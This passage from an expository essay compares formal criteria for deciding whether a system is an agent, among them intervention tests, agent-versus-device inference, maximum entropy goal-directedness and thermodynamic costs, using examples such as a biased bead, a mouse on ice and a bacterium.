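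The heat differs too. On the slope, the force does work that releases an average of $5.5\,kT$ of heat into the water every ten steps. On level ground, the bead releases no heat into the water on average. But the controller's memory fills with ten bits, and measuring and erasing them takes at least $6.9\,kT$, so the heat appears at the controller instead of around the bead. Similarly, in the experiment by Toyabe and colleagues, the beads gained free energy while the equipment used the energy this required.

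But a correlation between memory and motion doesn't show which influences the other. Suppose a camera beside the slope registers every step to the left correctly but mistakes a third of the steps to the right for steps to the left. Its readings and the bead's steps then have the same joint probabilities as the controller's looks and the other bead's steps, although the camera doesn't influence the bead. Recording the times would help, because the camera reacts after the step and the controller looks before it. If a draught could trip the camera first and push the bead afterwards, we would have to record the draught as well.

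The reply succeeds if we include enough variables, since different mechanisms must differ somewhere in a full physical description. But we still need a rule for deciding which joint laws belong to agents, and the physics doesn't supply one. If we chose every joint law with feedback, we would count the controller as an agent, but also the synthetic molecular motor, in which blocks tend to form behind a moving ring.

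### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to define agents, roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

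Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three icy squares. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times0.9 + 0.25\times0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. These numbers change places if we usually put the cheese on the left, or if we make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time. A mouse that learned of either change should start choosing left.

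Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure by giving every variable in a causal model a companion variable, its mechanism, which sets how the original variable depends on its causes. The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese are object-level variables. Its decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese are mechanisms. An experimenter changes either the slipperiness or the usual place of the cheese, holds the other fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes.

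Further interventions show what the mouse is adapting for. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position matters only as a means of getting the cheese. If its choice no longer affected its position, it would stop adjusting to the cheese too. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that agents choose the best available rule after every intervention. Another is that only decisions have rules that respond in this way, so the proof can't establish that nothing else does.

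The bead on the slope fails the test because it steps right three times in four whether we put a reward or a trap at the right-hand end of the line. The controller also fails. If we cross its wires so that "lock" leaves the bead free a little longer and "wait" locks it at once, the controller keeps issuing the same commands, and the bead now steps left three times in four.

A learning controller would pass the test because it tallies where the bead goes and swaps its two commands if the bead drifts the wrong way. The two wirings cause opposite drifts, so about nine steps typically give odds of 100 to 1 on which wiring is in place. While the wiring stays the same, the learning controller produces practically the same path law as the fixed controller and the slope. The test therefore separates a controller that learns what its commands do from one that doesn't, but it doesn't separate feedback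 from a constant force.

The ball in the bowl fails the test, although it seems to pass if we only reshape the bowl. The ball then rolls to the new lowest point, as if it had changed its policy to get as low as possible. But if we pin the ball in place and reshape the bowl again, the force along the surface still changes direction, even though it can no longer move the ball. An agent would have no reason to adjust an action that had no effect.

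It is less clear how a test for agents could exclude an electric current that splits between two wires. The current splits in the way that produces the least heat, and if we swap the wires' resistances, the larger share moves to the other wire. We can't stop the split from affecting the heat without also changing the resistances that determine the split.

Kenton and colleagues also consider a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent. They treat most trained machine-learning systems the same way. By this reasoning, the fixed controller and its programmer form an agent, and so do the slope and anyone who tilted the line to send beads to the right.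 A bacterium will keep swimming toward a poison that triggers its sugar receptors, so it counts as an agent only together with the evolution that shaped it. This makes evolution part of an agent, although the advocates of temporal depth deny that evolution can act purposefully.

### Which variables are mechanisms?

In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a reader objected that the test works only if someone has already sorted the variables into objects and mechanisms. To apply it to a physical system, we would first have to know what counts as a policy and which influences on it represent the effects of action. The reader doubted that these questions have right answers for a spinal reflex, or for an ant that joins a fight. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes the objection more precise. It gives two versions of essentially the same causal model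 of a mouse, one with mechanism variables and one without, and the test finds an agent only in the version that has them.

In a reply about *Discovering Agents*, one of its authors said that repetition is a natural way to sort the variables. If we put the mouse on the ice many times, a change that lasts through all the trials is a change to a mechanism, because the mouse can learn about it, while a change in a single trial is a change to an object. This works well for the mouse and for the learning controller, whose ticks serve as trials. A bacterium's life isn't divided into trials, so someone would have to decide how long a change must last to count as a change to a mechanism.

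Whether something counts as an agent also depends on which variables we include. If a model leaves out a decision but includes its effects, the procedure labels the effects as decisions. For example, if we leave out the learning controller, the procedure labels the bead's own steps as decisions. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning program in which one part advises another. The program contains two agents in a detailed model but one in a coarser model. The researchers accept that what counts as a decision depends on the choice of variables. This is a milder version of Samengo's claim that observers create agents by choosing boundaries, because experiments determine the answer once someone has chosen the variables.

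### Agents against devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can treat a system as an agent when ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the idea into a calculation. They describe a device by how its inputs lead to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues, allowing for some errors. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed actions averaged over the devices under consideration, and $M_g$ the same average over agents. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, then

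$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A mechanical description of the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

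Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices they considered react to the square in front of them and to their own last move, which allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The agents try to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

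| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

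The direct trip to the magenta balloon makes an agent more than 900 times as probable as a device. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence for an agent, partly because it is longer. The triangle that changes direction counts as an agent only if the analyst allows agents to switch goals. Otherwise, its score as an agent is 92.1, and the device description fits better.

For the bead, the method can't reach a verdict. Suppose the possible agents want to go either right or left, and the possible devices step right with some fixed but unknown probability. With the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, any path of ten steps with $r$ to the right has probability

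$$M_g = M_d = \frac{1}{11\binom{10}{r}}.$$

An agent that tries to go right but makes a mistake a quarter of the time has the same probability of taking any given path as a device that steps right three times in four. The probability that the bead is an agent stays at one half, however many steps it takes and in whichever direction.

Kenton and colleagues anticipate this problem, pointing out that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing its goal can't be much shorter than describing what it does. They also object that the method depends only on what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

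It is also difficult to choose prior probabilities for devices and agents. One option is to make longer programs less probable. But a device's program can include a planner, so any agent can also be described as a device using a fixed number of extra bits. The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed the factor by which those bits lower the device's probability. If we also penalize devices for computing time but don't penalize agents for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They consider the classification subjective because it depends on what the observer already knows and how easily the observer can use each kind of description.

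### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett's idea, but they measure a degree of goal-directedness. An analyst first chooses some variables as possible decisions and a utility $U$ that they might serve. For each average utility that is achievable, the analyst then finds the most random policy that achieves it, which is the rule of Maximum Caliber applied to decisions. The resulting policies represent every level of competence at the task. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better the most accurate of these policies predicts the actual decisions than random guessing does:

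$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\left\langle\sum_D\left[\ln\pi'(D\mid s_D) - \ln\frac{1}{n_D}\right]\right\rangle_\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the actual policy, $\pi'$ is one of the most random policies, $s_D$ is what the system can observe when it makes decision $D$, and $n_D$ is the number of options. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time has a MEG of 0.19 nats, and one that always does has 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options.

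For the bead, we can treat each step as a decision and the number of steps to the right as the utility. The most accurate policy steps right with probability 3/4, and the MEG over ten steps is 1.31 nats (1.89 bits), which is the relative entropy between the biased bead and the fair one. In general, MEG is the relative entropy between the actual policy and random choice, minus the part that the utility fails to explain. The bead therefore gets the same score whether a slope or a controller biases it.

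MEG improves on the unrestricted tilted path law by always using random choice as the baseline and by requiring the utility to belong to a set that the analyst specifies. Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, which is zero for any outcome that the system can't influence. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, although a change of sign could fix that. If the set includes utilities that depend on the system's own actions, however, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues recommend using other variables, such as the states that the actions lead to, but that doesn't help with the bead, because its positions reveal all its steps.

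The measure, MEG, was tested in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach the top right-hand corner without entering the cliff squares along the top row. Wind pushes the agent an extra square upward 30 per cent of the time. The optimal policy had a MEG of 37.8 nats for the true reward. A policy that deviated at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 nats, and one that deviated half the time scored 0.2.

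The researchers also used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility. For the policy that made a tenth of its moves at random, this raised the score to 26.1. The true reward may have fit this policy poorly because the policies used for comparison make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy made mistakes as often beside the cliff as elsewhere.

In another experiment, the goal grew from one square to two, three and four. The optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. Success at an easier task is usually weaker evidence of aiming at it. With the fitted utility, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those were the goal.

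A system can also score higher because it has more decisions to predict. The bead gains 0.13 nats per step, so after about 290 steps its score exceeds that of the optimal policy in the grid. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for goal-directedness, and a long record of a weak bias can contain a lot of evidence. Dividing by the maximum possible score would correct for length and give the bead 19 per cent.

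MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limits of MEG. Calculating it requires being able to run other policies in the same environment, and may be impractical for large problems. The score can be misleadingly low if the analyst leaves out the variable that the system's behavior is directed toward. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different places. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might help to separate true goals from goals that fit the behavior only under familiar conditions.

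### An interpretation for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, assume that a theorist knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. To attribute beliefs and a goal to the system, the theorist imagines an environment, which needn't resemble the real one. This environment receives the system's actions, returns its sensations, and sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't see. If no other behaviour would give a higher probability of at least one success, the theorist may treat the system as believing that it is in this environment and trying to succeed there.

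With this much freedom, every system has an interpretation. If success doesn't depend on what the system does, all behaviour is optimal, including a stone's. We could require an environment in which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one, but McGregor and colleagues prove that all deterministic systems, and no others, meet this condition. For any deterministic system, we can imagine an environment where any departure from its behaviour makes success impossible. Random systems fail the condition because random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, each of which is optimal if the mixture is.

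The randomly tumbling bacterium therefore fails the stricter condition, but an idealized planet meets it, since we can treat the planet as believing that it must keep to its orbit. The fixed controller, whose commands depend only on what it sees, also meets the condition. When it fails to react to crossed wires, we can interpret it as firmly believing that nobody has crossed them. McGregor and colleagues regard the result as a challenge to any method that identifies agents by their behaviour, like that of Orseau and colleagues. Such a method needs a reason to prefer some interpretations to others, and a prior probability can provide one.

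A theorist can also update the beliefs attributed to a system consistently over time, using an unusual rule: apply Bayes' rule after each observation, but also assume that the system hasn't succeeded yet. For example, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the system has already succeeded, but it can't tell whether it has. If it has, action A would bring a second success; otherwise, only action B would succeed. The system should choose B, because a second success adds nothing.

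McGregor and colleagues say that their framework can't yet identify the better or more natural interpretations. They suspect that the solution involves limits on memory and other resources, and have begun working on it. For a system without memory, the best policy can be random. Under a theory that allowed for such limits, the bacterium's tumbling might therefore count as part of a sensible strategy.

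### Biehl's entities

These methods begin with a system that someone has already separated from its surroundings. Biehl tried to find the systems first. His world is a Markov chain of many variables, such as a row of cells that change at every step. His candidates are patterns, each consisting of particular values of certain cells at certain times. To find out whether a pattern holds together, he compares its probability with the product of the probabilities of its parts:

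$$\log_2\frac{p(\text{pattern})}{\prod_b p(\text{part } b)}.$$

A pattern is an entity if this quantity is positive for every way of dividing it.

Suppose a cell starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and then keeps its value. Three 1s in a row have a probability of 1/2. If we split them into one and two, the product of the parts' probabilities is 1/4 and the quantity is 1 bit. If we split them into three, it is 2 bits. The pattern is an entity because the quantity is positive for every division. If a fair coin toss set the cell's value at each step instead, the quantity would be zero for every division, and the pattern would not be an entity.

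A stone that stays in one place would qualify as an entity, which is reasonable because entities are only candidates for agents. Biehl also defined perception and action. Roughly, an entity perceives if differences in its environment affect what it does next, and acts if it could do different things next in the same environment. But he held that agents are also goal-directed, and he had no definition of goal-directedness. His method could therefore identify entities that perceive and act, but not which of them had goals. MEG doesn't fill this gap because it needs variables that exist in every run, whereas one of Biehl's patterns can occur in one history and be absent from another.

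### Learning and self-maintenance

Kagan and colleagues look for agency in how a system processes information. They describe three classes of system by how an input $I(t)$ leads to a response $R(t)$. In Class I, the system only scales the input and adds noise:

$$R(t) = \alpha(t)\,I(t) + \varepsilon(t),$$

where the factor $\alpha$ doesn't depend on the input. Class II systems apply a fixed transformation, which can filter the input or combine it with earlier inputs. In Class III, the system's own activity changes the transformation. Kagan and colleagues propose that agents must belong to Class III, but they don't claim that everything in Class III is an agent.

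A Rube Goldberg machine, however elaborate, is in Class I, and an electronic low-pass filter is in Class II. The fixed controller would be in Class II and the learning controller in Class III, so the hierarchy separates them at the same point as Kenton and colleagues' test. A river might also reach Class III, because its flow carves the bed that directs later flow. This would not be an objection if being in Class III is treated as necessary for agency but not sufficient.

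The classes can be hard to apply. Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I, where one could recover the input from the output except for noise, but an on/off output doesn't reveal the exact temperature. They put "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although these also switch fully on or off.

The boundary between Class II and Class III also depends on how we describe a system. The learning controller seems to change its rule when it swaps its commands. But if we treat the choice between the two sets of commands as part of its memory, one fixed rule covers everything it does, and it belongs in Class II. Much the same problem arises when we sort variables into objects and mechanisms.

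*A Matter of Time* objects to calling a system an agent whenever an observer can find a state that the system prefers. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable behaviour, but the standards by which they succeed or fail have different origins. The paper objects to basing agency on free energy for a similar reason, since pendulums, power grids and candles may all have probabilistic steady-state descriptions. On the biological route it describes, agency begins when a system that regenerates its own organization also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of possible futures.

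The learning controller is flexible, but it fails this condition because it doesn't build or repair its sensor, barriers or wires. A bacterium makes its own receptors and motors, so the remaining question is whether its short memory of sugar levels amounts to anticipation.

### Do these criteria replace the thermodynamic ones?

Heat, work and entropy production don't appear in Kenton and colleagues' definition, in MEG or in the formal versions of the intentional stance. All of these would give the same result for a simulated mouse however much energy the computer used.

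Thermodynamics still limits which physical systems can keep passing a test of adaptation. The learning controller has to store what happened, compare it with what should have happened, and overwrite old records with new ones. The bead's controller needs at least $6.9\,kT$ every ten steps even without learning anything, and keeping a tally takes more energy. A system at equilibrium can't keep doing this, because learning has a direction in time. In practice, any agent that keeps learning must therefore produce entropy.

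The path measures also remain useful as parts of the newer criteria. MEG uses relative entropy with a fixed baseline and a restricted set of possible goals. Tests by intervention compare several path laws, one for each change to the world, while the earlier criteria used only one. These additions complete the physical description by specifying what to compare, but the analyst has to choose the decisions, goals and interventions.

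The self-maintenance requirement in *A Matter of Time* connects the two kinds of criteria more directly, because a cell can't rebuild its parts without a supply of free energy. To check the requirement, we have to find out whether the cell used the energy to make new receptors or only heated the surrounding broth, which we can't learn just by measuring how much energy it dissipates.
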